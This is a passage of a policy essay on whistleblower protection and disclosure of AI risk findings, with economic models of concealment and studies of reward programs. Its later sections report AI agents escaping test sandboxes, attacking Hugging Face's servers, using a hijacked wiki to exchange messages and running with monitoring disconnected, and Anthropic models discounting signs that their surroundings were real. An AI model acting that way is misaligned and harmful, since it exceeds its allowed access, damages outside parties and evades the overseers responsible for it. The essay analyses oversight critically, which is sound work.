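On October 29, Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman. They called the researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and asked what information they had shared, with whom, and why sharing it was a fireable offense. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. According to Constantin, they wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and gave OpenAI until November 13 to answer 11 sets of questions.

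The lawmakers noted OpenAI's position that it had fired the three for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Their own description, that OpenAI had fired the researchers "for sharing information with an outside AI safety group," goes further than the public evidence and does not fit Wang's account at all.

It is unclear whether OpenAI answered by the deadline. The lawmakers had little power to compel an answer because Republicans held the House majority and so controlled committee subpoenas. In an earlier exchange about the Hugging Face breach, Casar had complained that OpenAI was unwilling to give members of Congress the information they had requested, according to his office.

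OpenAI's reply to Congressman Greg Casar's first letter referred him to material including METR's and Redwood's independent assessments of the breach, according to a follow-up letter on his office's website. The company was therefore relying on outside evaluators to help inform Congress roughly a month before it fired the employee who had been METR's technical contact.

### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

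AI companies increasingly invite independent evaluators in. In September 2026 Anthropic said it would let evaluators such as METR verify its safety practices and assess its models. On September 12 Altman called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have.

On September 29 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred term for AI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list the six as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord is two pages long and describes four layers of control over the most capable models, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

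- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

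Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord does not make an evaluator a protected recipient, which would require a change in the law. The evaluator reports its findings to the board committee, so a regulator would learn of them only if the company or the evaluator chose to pass them on.

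OpenAI fired the researchers two days after signing the accord. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Karl Koch (2026) wrote that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so. They argued more broadly that under a voluntary system a company shares what it wants and hides the rest. They pointed out that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach only after Hugging Face had announced it, and kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it.

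The comparison with the accord is not quite fair, since a company that invites an evaluator to test its safety controls has not agreed to let any employee tell any outside group anything. It is also not known whether the researchers shared what OpenAI had promised evaluators. The broader argument is stronger, and it does not depend on what these three people did. If a company alone decides what its evaluator may hear, and can fire an employee who says more, the evaluator is likely to miss what the company most wants to hide.

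Bullock did not explain in the post why the law should not protect these disclosures, but the careers of the three researchers suggest a reason. Korbak had worked at Anthropic before joining OpenAI, Balesni helped found Apollo Research, which studies AI misalignment, and Wang had led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute. People move between AI companies and the organizations that evaluate them, so an evaluator who hears a secret this year might work for a competitor next year. A law that protected disclosures to any safety group would expose companies to that risk and give them no say in which groups learned their secrets.

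It can be hard to tell authorized from unauthorized sharing with evaluators, because an employee may be allowed to tell the same organization some things but not others. Korbak was doing his job when he told METR something that OpenAI had approved, but he was breaking the company's rules if he went a little further than it wanted. During an unusual investigation, with many calls and messages, it could be hard to notice when that happened. A careful employee would therefore tell the evaluator as little as possible. OpenAI could largely avoid this by listing in writing what its staff may tell a named evaluator without asking. The researchers requested clear rules on working with outside groups and a public commitment to openness.

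Written rules would still leave the decision to the company. A legislature could go further by protecting employees who tell an evaluator that has a written agreement with the company and a duty to keep secrets. That would address much of the worry about competitors, because the company would have chosen the evaluator and set the terms of secrecy.

Financial auditing is a useful precedent. Listed companies must have outside auditors, and company officers may not mislead those auditors. If an auditor reports to the board that management has failed to deal with a serious illegal act, the board has one business day to tell the SEC. If it does not, the auditor must. The law gives auditors, who are private parties, a formal role in enforcing candor toward regulators, but it also imposes duties on them.

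Copying only part of this arrangement could backfire. AI companies do not have to admit evaluators, so if employees gained a legal right to confide in them, a cautious company might invite fewer or give them less access. Auditors face this problem less because a listed company cannot choose to go without an audit.

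## Whether the prospect of a report makes companies more candid

Whistleblowing can work by detection, when an insider's report reveals something a company was hiding. It can also work by deterrence, when the prospect of a report leads a company to tell the truth or drop the misconduct before anyone speaks. Volkswagen's confession, which came after one employee had talked, may be a partial example of deterrence.

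Detection is much easier to measure than deterrence. Tips, lawsuits and fines leave records, but a company that is honest because it fears its employees will report it looks the same from outside as one that is honest on principle. A fall in the number of tips is also hard to interpret, because companies may have less to hide or employees may have become more afraid to report.

### When concealment pays

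When a company discovers a fact that would force it to delay a product, it can tell the regulator or conceal the fact. Telling the regulator costs the company D, which covers the delay, the repairs and any lost sales. Concealment costs nothing if nobody reveals the fact, but D plus a penalty F if somebody does. If the chance that somebody reveals it is q, concealment costs q × (D + F) on average, which is less than D whenever q is below D/(D + F).

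If D is $100 million and F is $400 million, the threshold is 100/500, or 20 percent. A company that puts the chance of exposure at 15 percent expects concealment to cost $75 million, which is $25 million less than disclosure.

California's SB 53 sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. If disclosure would cost a company $100 million, and exposure would cost the same amount plus the fine, concealment is less expensive unless the chance of exposure exceeds 99 percent. Ten violations would lower that threshold only to 91 percent. The fine can still matter when disclosure costs little. If telling the regulator costs $250,000, a $1 million fine makes disclosure the less expensive choice once the chance of exposure passes 20 percent.

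The chance of exposure depends on how many people know the fact and how willing each is to report it. If each has a 2 percent chance of reporting, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n people reports is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. For 11 people that is 19.9 percent, just under the 20 percent threshold. A twelfth person raises it to 21.5 percent, and disclosure becomes the cheaper choice. The table shows how many people must know the fact for disclosure to be cheaper at other penalties, when disclosure costs $100 million.

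| Penalty for concealment | Concealment pays if the chance of exposure is below | People who must know, at 2% each |
|---|---|---|
| $400 million | 20% | 12 |
| $100 million | 50% | 35 |
| $10 million | 91% | 119 |
| $1 million | 99% | 229 |
| None | 100% | No number is enough |

Whistleblower laws aim to raise each person's chance of reporting. If that chance rose from 2 to 4 percent, six people instead of 12 would be enough in the first row.

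The last row describes facts that no rule requires a company to report. If Boeing was right that no rule required it to report the ten-second simulator test, and if it expected no other harm from exposure, then staying silent could never have left it worse off than disclosing the test, however many employees knew.

Companies usually expect harm beyond the fine, so F also includes lawsuits, lost customers and a regulator that no longer trusts them. The model also leaves out some things that favor concealment. A company that hides a problem postpones the cost, and the manager who decides may have collected a bonus and moved on before anyone finds out. Managers also don't know the true value of q, and their guess may be far too low if nobody they know has ever reported anything.

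### Why twelve people may not be enough

The calculation assumes that each employee decides independently, but colleagues share many of the same reasons for keeping quiet. At OpenAI, departing employees signed similar agreements and faced the same threat to their equity. If a company fires someone who spoke up, everyone who hears about it becomes more cautious. Each employee may also assume that somebody else will report the problem.

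Suppose that nobody dares to report in nine companies out of ten, and that each employee in the tenth has a 20 percent chance of reporting. The average is still 2 percent, but the chance that at least one of 12 people reports is now about 9 percent across all ten companies, less than half the earlier figure. Managers also have some idea which kind of company they run. Those in the nine fearful companies have no report to worry about, while those in the tenth face a 93 percent chance of one, so deterrence may work best where people already speak freely.

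The number of people who know may also be small. If only the four authorized representatives known to have heard of Boeing's ten-second test could have reported it, and each had a 2 percent chance of doing so, the chance of a report would have been about 8 percent.

The threat of a report can also make a company less candid with its own staff, because telling fewer people lowers the chance of exposure. Cutting the group from 12 to 6 lowers that chance from 21.5 to 11.4 percent. An outsider would find it hard to prove this motive, since companies often have good reasons to restrict sensitive information. The restriction can make the product more dangerous, because engineers who need the fact no longer have it.

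### Who brings fraud to light

No study gives a realistic figure for each person's chance of reporting. As Lockhart (2024) points out in *The Inside Track*, the reports that people never make are very hard to measure. Researchers have mostly worked backward from misconduct that became public.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They started from shareholder lawsuits, removed the weak ones, and searched about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed each fraud. Among the groups they thought traditional accounts had neglected, employees exposed the most frauds, at 17 percent. Industry regulators and the media exposed 13 percent each, auditors 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent.

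The study credited only whoever began the process of exposing a fraud. For Enron, that was the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal*, not Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the Enron whistleblower. This method may understate the role of employees, because an employee may have secretly tipped off the journalist who got the credit.

In health care, where whistleblowers can often bring qui tam suits, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. The gap remained after Dyck and colleagues controlled for other differences between industries, and they concluded that money motivates people to come forward. But part of the gap could exist because an employee who sues leaves a court record, while one who quietly calls a reporter may leave no trace.

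The study also shows why employees might stay quiet. In 45 percent of the cases that employees exposed, the whistleblower did not come forward by name. Of those who did, 82 percent said that the company had fired them, pushed them out or substantially changed their duties. The study found no evidence that the protection in the 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley Act had made employees more likely to expose fraud, but its sample ended only two years after the law passed.

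All 216 cases became public, so the study cannot show how many frauds stayed hidden or how many companies decided against fraud because they feared an employee would report it.

### Whether money brings better reports

To test whether larger rewards produce more reports, researchers need rewards to change for some people and not for others. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) uses three federal appeals court decisions that improved relators' prospects under the False Claims Act, for example by increasing the damages or penalties on which their share depends. Because each decision applied only in the states that court covers, the paper compares suits there with suits elsewhere, using more than 5,000 suits filed from 1994 to 2012.

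After the decisions, relators filed 6.9 percent more suits in the affected courts. The Justice Department's investigations became 36.5 percent longer, and the share of suits it joined and the share that settled each rose by about 3 percent. All three changes suggest that the extra suits were not mostly worthless, since the department would be expected to drop worthless suits quickly. The evidence is indirect, because a company may settle a weak case to avoid the higher cost of a trial, and a long investigation may just be a complicated one.

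The study also followed up to 1,168 whistleblowers. Only 21 percent of the employees reported no retaliation in their lawsuits, and more than a third said the company had fired them. Among 89 whose profiles could be found on a professional networking site, finding a new job took about a year on average, and 52 percent moved to a job as good as the old one or better. Even ten years later, whistleblowers had annual incomes up to 8.6 percent, or about $6,500, lower than those of similar colleagues at the same company. They could expect a reward of about $140,000.

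By this measure, the reward more than covers the loss for an ordinary employee. But Dey and colleagues estimated income from the median income of each person's neighborhood, so a whistleblower who lost a job and stayed in the same house might show no loss. The average reward also doesn't show how much depends on luck, since many suits recover nothing.

### Whether companies change their behavior

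The SEC's award program covered all listed companies at almost the same time, so there was no obvious group to compare them with. *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, by Berger and Lee, used differences in state law instead. By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had their own False Claims Acts covering financial fraud. If such a state's pension fund owned stock in a company, accounting fraud there might count as fraud against the state, and a whistleblower could sue for a share of the money. Because these companies already faced paid whistleblowers, the SEC program should have changed less for them than for the rest.

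Berger and Lee measured fraud with the F-score, a statistical estimate of how likely a company is to have manipulated its accounts. After the SEC program took effect, the estimated probability fell by 12 to 22 percent at the newly exposed companies relative to the others. The state laws had earlier reduced it by 11.5 percent, and by more where whistleblowers stood to gain more money. They combined the midpoint of their range, 17 percent, with an estimate that 11.2 percent of large listed companies commit fraud at any time, which implies that the program kept about 1.9 percent of such companies from committing fraud.

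Berger and Lee's study is probably the best evidence for the kind of deterrence that matters to regulators, because a company that falsifies its accounts is deceiving the SEC as well as investors. Its main weakness is that it relies on the F-score, which flags suspicious-looking accounts rather than proven frauds. The study also does not try to measure what the program costs companies.

Wiedman and Zhu (2023) found in *The deterrent effect of the SEC Whistleblower Program* that fraud in financial reports became significantly less likely after the program began, controlling for economic trends and the rest of Dodd-Frank. The drop was concentrated in companies with weak internal reporting systems, whose employees are more likely to go straight to the SEC. They traced it to better internal whistleblower programs and more capable members on audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee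 a company's accounts. The prospect of a report to the SEC therefore seems to have made some companies listen to their own employees.

Investors also seem to have expected the program to do more good than harm. *A Lobbying Approach to Evaluating the Whistleblower Provisions* (Baloria, Marquardt and Wiedman, 2015) compared share prices around 21 events in the making of the rules. American companies, which the rules covered, did significantly better than foreign ones. The study did not measure how companies behaved afterwards.

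Health care offers a much larger estimate, though it measures Medicare savings from whistleblower suits rather than candor itself. *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (Leder-Luis 2023) examined four groups of successful qui tam suits, each over one kind of suspect Medicare billing. For each group, it used similar treatments not involved in the suits to estimate what Medicare would have spent if nobody had sued. The settlements totaled $1.9 billion, while the estimated savings over the first five years were $18.9 billion, after subtracting the extra that Medicare spent on substitute treatments. Federal agencies and courts spent less than $108.5 million on whistleblower suits in 2018.

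Economists call these savings specific deterrence because they come from the kind of billing that a whistleblower had already identified. The average suit probably saves far less, since Leder-Luis chose some of the largest successful cases. Leder-Luis did not measure general deterrence, which is the effect on other conduct that nobody has reported yet. General deterrence matters more for candor, because a regulator most needs a company to volunteer what no employee has mentioned.

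### Making it safer to speak

If fear keeps employees quiet, reducing what they stand to lose should produce more reports even without a reward. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) tested this with large increases in unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. Employees then filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator, and violations and penalties rose. The effect was concentrated at companies where retaliation was more likely. The test is useful because the benefit increases were unrelated to whistleblowing and did not reward reports.

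Laws against retaliation also seem to work if breaking them is expensive. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, studied a doctrine that state courts adopted at different times. It lets workers sue if an employer fires them for reporting wrongdoing or claiming compensation for an injury, and juries can add punitive damages. Only California had adopted it in 1970, but 42 states had by 1990. Workplace injuries and illnesses fell by 11 to 13 percent, starting the year after a state adopted it.

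Statutory protection had a weaker and less consistent effect, and helped more where the penalties for employers were larger. A law that forbids retaliation but gives victims little may therefore have little effect. The study cannot show how much of the improvement came from whistleblowing, because the doctrine also protected injured workers who claimed compensation, and employers have a financial reason to avoid those claims.

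A regulator can also encourage reports by publicizing its cases. OSHA issued a press release when the penalty for a safety violation exceeded a set amount. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, compared counties where OSHA had issued a release with counties in the same state where the penalty had been too small for one. Their sample included 554 releases between 2003 and 2023.

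After a release, tips about nearby workplaces in the same industry rose by about 15 percent, inspections by 14 percent, and violations and fines by 21 percent. Injuries fell by an estimated 144 over the next two years. Tips increased only when the news media covered the release, and the increase was concentrated after releases that mentioned the whistleblower program and in states with strong unions. It disappeared after about six months.

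Employees therefore seem to respond to signs that the agency handles tips competently. The fall in injuries is harder to attribute to the extra tips, because employers may also have seen the release in the news and become more careful. Heese and Leonelli acknowledge that earlier research had found that effect.

Promising to protect employees from retaliation may be less helpful than it sounds. Researchers who studied company hotline policies suggested that explicit promises can make employees more aware of the danger, according to the American Accounting Association. They recommended that companies publicize cases in which an employee spoke up successfully.

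### Reports inside the company

Many warnings never reach a regulator because employees give them to the company instead, which may be the quickest way to get a problem fixed. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) examined nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more internal reports faced fewer government fines and lawsuits, and the amounts were smaller, according to U4's *Responses to common challenges encountered when establishing internal whistleblowing mechanisms*.

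Companies with more hotline reports tend to face fewer legal cases. One explanation is that employees use a hotline when they trust it, and the company can then fix problems before they become cases. But well-run companies may have both better hotlines and fewer violations. Even so, the result makes it risky for a regulator to treat a large number of internal reports as evidence against a company. Managers who expected regulators to do this would have a reason to discourage reporting.

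### The case against paying

*Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* (2014) contains some of the most detailed official objections to rewards. Britain's two main financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, wrote it for a parliamentary committee after visiting American agencies in autumn 2013. They concluded that rewards would be unlikely to bring them more or better reports, and that the American system gave very large sums to a few people and nothing to almost everyone else.

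They also expected several kinds of harm:

- People might pass on rumors or make malicious accusations in the hope of a payment.
- A trader might draw others into illegal deals in order to report them.
- A court might distrust a witness who stood to gain from a conviction.
- Employees might go to the regulator for money instead of telling their company.

The regulators also objected that people who work in regulated finance may already have a duty to be open with the regulator, so an award would pay them for doing what they must do anyway. This objection applies only to industries with a similar duty.

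Some of this is weaker now. When the regulators visited, the SEC program was about two years old, and only a handful of people had qualified for an award. The SEC received 12,322 tips in fiscal 2022 and about 15,000 in 2025, excluding the two most prolific senders that year. The regulators also named no case of entrapment. But whistleblower cases at the FCA rose by 55 percent in 2012 and 42 percent in 2013 without any awards, so a rise in tips is not by itself evidence that awards work.

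Their most important point for candor has held up better. Fewer than 1 percent of British whistleblowing cases led to a fine, because most disclosures helped regulators with day-to-day supervision of companies. If awards depended on fines, almost none of those reports would earn one, even though they give regulators information they do not already have.

#### Whether money undermines internal reporting

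Dey and colleagues found that the share of relators who had first reported the problem inside the company did not fall when rewards rose. In Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019), an earlier version of that study, the share was about half. Relators were less likely to report internally at poorly governed companies, which were also less likely to investigate and more likely to retaliate, so bypassing the company was often sensible. But the sample contains only people who eventually sued, so it excludes employees who reported a problem internally and did not sue because the company fixed it.

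Rewards might also put off people who would have reported out of duty, if they feel that payment degrades the act. In a study published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank, Lockhart reviewed the research and found little evidence of this under the American programs. In one experiment, payments of about $1,000 for reporting minor offenses did put people off, but the effect largely disappeared when the sums were large.

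Korea's experience with rewards for reporting cartels was similar. The program produced fewer than ten reports in its first four years. The maximum reward then rose from $19,000 in 2002 to $2.8 million in 2012, and scholars credit the increase with helping make Korea one of the most active enforcers against cartels. A very small reward may therefore be worse than none.

#### Whether money delays reports

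Frauds usually grow, so a whistleblower whose award depends on the size of the fraud has a reason to wait before reporting it. The British government gave this as one of its reasons for rejecting rewards in 2014, according to Compliance Week. In an experiment by Scheetz and Wall, knowing about the Dodd-Frank awards appeared to make office workers and managers more inclined to delay. Interviews suggested that participants were confused about whether the award depended on the size of the fraud or the size of the sanctions.

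The experiment recorded what people said they would do, but real whistleblowers face pressure to report sooner, because a colleague may report first and the SEC pays less to people who wait too long. Even a short delay, however, could matter more when the public is in danger than it does in accounting fraud.

#### Britain's change of direction

Lockhart interviewed 39 people in four countries and recommended rewards only as part of a wider system that protects all whistleblowers. More than half of her North American interviewees thought that rewards were deterring crime. This majority included four of the six current and former officials and all four whistleblower lawyers, and both groups had reasons to think well of the programs. The stronger support for deterrence in her study comes from research such as Berger and Lee's.

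When RUSI published the study in December 2024, the director of the Serious Fraud Office, Nick Ephgrave, said it made an "unanswerable" case for reform, according to the law firm Ashurst. In November 2025 Britain's tax authority introduced a scheme that pays informants up to 30 percent of the extra tax it collects when that tax exceeds £1.5 million. Linklaters' *A price on information* reported that the FCA's chief executive was "not in principle opposed" to paying whistleblowers. Official positions have changed considerably since 2014, but that is not new evidence that rewards work. Tax Adviser's *Cash for information* warned that the tax scheme could bring opportunistic reports and strain the staff who sort them.

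Nguyen, in a working paper on health care fraud, concluded that potential relators are held back more by a lack of ability to pursue cases than by a lack of incentives. If so, larger awards would do little to replace government enforcement where it has shrunk. Managers who see an agency losing staff may also think a report is less likely to have consequences, even if their employees are as willing to report as before.

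### What an AI developer has to fear

If California added awards to SB 53 at the SEC's rates of 10 to 30 percent, a person whose report led to a single maximum fine of $1 million would receive $100,000 to $300,000. If the state also copied the SEC's rule that sanctions must exceed $1 million, that person would receive no award.

A 30 percent award would match the nearly $2 million in equity that Daniel Kokotajlo risked at OpenAI if the fine were about $6.7 million. A 10 percent award would require a $20 million fine. For an employee who saw only an even chance of success, the fine would have to be twice as large. OpenAI has since promised not to cancel vested equity, so a researcher there would now mainly risk future pay and unvested shares.

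An award of $300,000 could be large or small next to the income a researcher loses by reporting. The relators in the False Claims Act study lost 8.6 percent of their income. For someone earning $557,000, the median pay reported for engineers at Anthropic, the same percentage loss would be about $48,000 a year, and the award would cover about six years of it. But the average relator changed jobs in an economy with many employers, while only a few companies train the most capable models. A researcher whom all of them refused to hire would lose much more.

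Tying awards to fines also gives whistleblowers too little reward for preventing harm. Leder-Luis points out that relators receive a share of the money already lost but nothing for the fraud their suits prevent. The problem could be far worse in AI, where a warning that stopped the release of a dangerous model might prevent enormous harm and lead to no fine. A legislature could instead set a minimum award for an accurate report of a serious danger, although an official would then have to decide which dangers were serious.

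Raising the penalty would probably do more to change a developer's calculation. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue on developers of general-purpose models, or $300 million for a developer with $10 billion in revenue. If disclosure would cost $100 million, the chance of a report needed to make disclosure the cheaper choice falls from 99 percent under SB 53 to 25 percent. Fifteen people, each with a 2 percent chance of reporting, would be enough to pass that threshold. Securities law can work similarly for developers that raise money from investors. With a penalty as large as the $200 million that Boeing paid the SEC, the threshold would be one third.

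These penalties and the findings on accounting fraud apply only where a company has broken a rule. Accounting fraud is also easier to police because there are standard forms, outside auditors and an experienced agency. A developer that decides not to mention a worrying test result may have broken no rule, and nobody has measured whether the prospect of a report changes that kind of decision.

A developer could also respond to the threat of reports by not running a test. Employees would then have no result to reveal, and the company would avoid both the harm from disclosing one and the penalty for concealing it. SB 53 prevents this only for tests that a large developer has promised in its published safety framework to run, and the developer decides which tests to promise.

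## Whether insider reports can replace companies' own disclosure of AI risk findings

Frontier AI developers have to report very little of what they learn about the dangers of their models. California's SB 53 gives them 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send that office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. But most of the incidents the law lists involve an injury or worse. No federal law gives AI developers a general duty to report AI risk findings. The Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's AI task force, has told companies to report rogue behavior immediately and fix it, according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue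 AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). That instruction does not carry the penalties of a statute.

Insiders might fill this gap. For their reports to replace disclosure by the company, a regulator would have to learn from an employee roughly what a candid company would have told it. That requires six things:

1. Someone inside the company knows the finding.
2. That person sees it as something to report.
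3. The person is willing to report it.
4. The report reaches an agency able to judge it.
5. It arrives in time for the agency to act.
6. It conveys as much as the company could, including logs, methods and reassuring results.

Because all six conditions must hold, one weak condition can defeat the argument. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each condition holds 80 percent of the time when the ones before it do. All six then hold about 26 percent of the time. If employees are willing to report only 10 percent of the time and the other five conditions stay at 80 percent, the figure drops to about 3 percent. Doubling employees' willingness raises it only to about 7 percent. A report that does not replace the company's disclosure can still start an inquiry, as one Volkswagen employee's remark did. The incidents of 2026 suggest which conditions are weakest.

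### What people at OpenAI knew

In July 2026, AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little human supervision, attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days while running on experimental OpenAI models. Hundreds of agents took part, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), which opened the state's lawsuit against OpenAI on November 16. OpenAI has acknowledged that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and reached a limited amount of private data, according to Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026).

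KQED reported that Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own tests. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, while the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote in a July 31 letter that they understood OpenAI's security team had eventually found the activity on its own. In both accounts, Hugging Face knew first. If nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack while it was happening, no insider could have reported it then, whatever protection or reward the law offered.

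At Volkswagen and Boeing, people had written the software or sat in the simulator, but an AI agent can do something nobody asked for, and the only trace may be in records nobody has read. According to Constantin, OpenAI said on October 29 that when it replayed the events, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. So the evidence was probably in OpenAI's own data, although one would expect monitors built after an incident to catch it.

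People at OpenAI did know about earlier trouble. According to a letter from the Office of Congressman Greg Casar, agents first got past the barrier between the tests and the internet on May 26, and the company's security systems flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5. The tests continued each time. OpenAI's own August 26 report acknowledged that it had seen models escaping in late May and let the test run (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) summarized the report as showing that the company had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

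California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs. If someone saw a sign and ignored it, at least one person could have gone to a regulator, but if everyone missed it, no one could have. The allegation leaves both possibilities open.

The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. Probably no single employee knew of them all. A manager can order every team to search its records and count the incidents, but an engineer who saw one could have reported only that one.

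Nobody inside seems to have known about the attack, but several people must have known about the weakness that made it possible. A report of the weakness would have been more useful to a regulator, since the weakness came first.

### Recognizing something worth reporting

An employee who watched an agent break out of a test in May might not have thought to tell the government. Because the agents' task was to hack, getting out could look like a sign of skill, or like a flaw in the test to fix before the next run. Radar Digital pointed out that the 80 incidents were not necessarily successful attacks on outsiders, so the total may mix serious events with trivial ones. Someone who saw only one might not have known which kind it was.

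The German wiki incident is a clearer case of people knowing and not telling. OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site and used it to exchange messages. Reuters reported this on September 4, and OpenAI confirmed that it had known and had not reported it, according to *A string of controversies hits OpenAI, Anthropic* (Forlini, 2026). Nolan wrote that the company had reportedly known for months before independent researchers revealed it.

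It is not known why no insider spoke up first. Some may have been afraid, and others may have assumed that management would have reported the incident if it were serious. SB 53 would have been little help to them, since a hijacked wiki falls far short of 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. OpenAI has since conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosing incidents, so its employees probably did not know what the company ought to disclose.

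The outside researchers found the wiki incident because it happened on somebody else's website, and Hugging Face could see the attack for the same reason. Agents that misbehave on other people's computers leave traces that a stranger may come across. A failed safeguard, or a test showing that a model could help someone build a weapon, leaves no such trace outside the company, so a regulator can learn of it only from the company or its insiders.

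### The two employees who warned executives

Months before the July attack, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. *The New York Times* reported this on September 29, and The Straits Times reprinted the article as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

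Of the insiders in the public record, these two came closest to showing that insider reports could replace company disclosure. They knew about a serious weakness, saw that it mattered and put their concern in writing. But they raised it with management, as the engineers at Volkswagen and Boeing had done. Nothing published so far suggests that either of them went to an agency, though an agency might have kept their report confidential. Two days after the article appeared, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, which is unlikely to have encouraged others to go further.

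Other employees have spoken publicly, but in more general terms. California's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a "meaningful risk" that rapid progress will soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. That forecast may be right, but an agency cannot investigate it as it could have investigated the two emails.

It is hard to say which agency should have received them, because no American agency inspects AI tests. The two that have pursued OpenAI hardest are the California attorney general's office and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. In mid-October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for documents, including some on security incidents and safeguards, and it plans to make executives testify. Both offices are good at investigating deception, but they would not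 ordinarily have to judge whether a company is monitoring an AI model well enough.

An employee could have treated the technical question as a legal one. According to California, OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. An email telling executives that the monitoring was inadequate would be evidence that this assurance was misleading and that the executives knew it. But to see that, the employee had to compare an internal problem with the company's public statements, which lawyers are more used to doing than engineers.

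### What OpenAI told Congress

In an August 10 letter, the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had been monitoring the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The office also asked whether models under evaluation ran on a separate system that was unmonitored by default, as press reports had suggested, and whether models had disabled monitoring in any earlier test.

In its reply, which lawmakers date to August 31, OpenAI said its engineers were building "automated shutdown capabilities" for AI systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). The Next Web (2026) noted that OpenAI had already described this work publicly. For now, staff receive automatic alerts and pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

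The reply included much less about the past. Casar's office wrote that a footnote acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" without describing or counting them. The House Democrats' letter of October 29 pointed out that the reply also did not mention the two employees' warnings. Nothing public shows that anything in the reply was false, and OpenAI may have regarded the emails as an ordinary internal disagreement. But Casar had asked about monitoring, and a candid reply would have disclosed that two employees had told executives it was inadequate.

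The lawmakers could spot the omission only because *The New York Times* had learned about the emails, four weeks after OpenAI's reply. Whoever told the newspaper was a leaker, not a whistleblower, but Congress learned something from the leak that neither OpenAI nor any official channel had told it.

But a leak does not oblige anyone to answer questions. Casar had asked about the reported cases in which monitoring was disconnected during earlier tests, and in September his office wrote that the question was still unanswered. An agency with subpoena power could have done much more with the same information, especially if it had arrived before the attack.

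### Whether a report could have come in time

At least five weeks passed between the first escape on May 26 and the attack in July. An employee who noticed the escape, thought about it for a week and found a lawyer could still have written to an agency by mid-June. The two employees who emailed executives had even more time.

The agency would then have needed to read the report, understand it and persuade or compel OpenAI to change its tests. No American agency could simply have ordered the company to stop. California is now asking a court for an injunction, but it sued about four months after the attack, when it could draw on everything that had come out by then. The state is very unlikely to have acted within five weeks because of an email about something that might happen. The quickest fix was for the executives to listen to the two employees.

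An insider's report also could not have stopped the attack once it began, even if somebody at OpenAI had noticed, because the attack was over in two and a half days. Insiders are far better placed to warn about lasting conditions, such as poor monitoring, than about events that unfold in hours. The company itself has to notice fast-moving events and call the victim.

### What only the company can supply

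Even a well-informed insider usually has only part of the record. If an employee handed over ten transcripts of agents behaving badly, a regulator would want to know whether those were ten out of twenty or ten out of ten thousand, how the company had set up the tests, and whether the same model behaved well after a change. The employee may not know the answers, or may be angry enough to leave out those that favor the company.

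Anthropic's reports on its own models illustrate what a company's disclosure can add to insider reports. Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it explained that the models had been given to understand that they were in a simulation, but a faulty setup had connected them to the internet. Anthropic still judged their behavior misaligned because they discounted signs that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in any of the four incidents.

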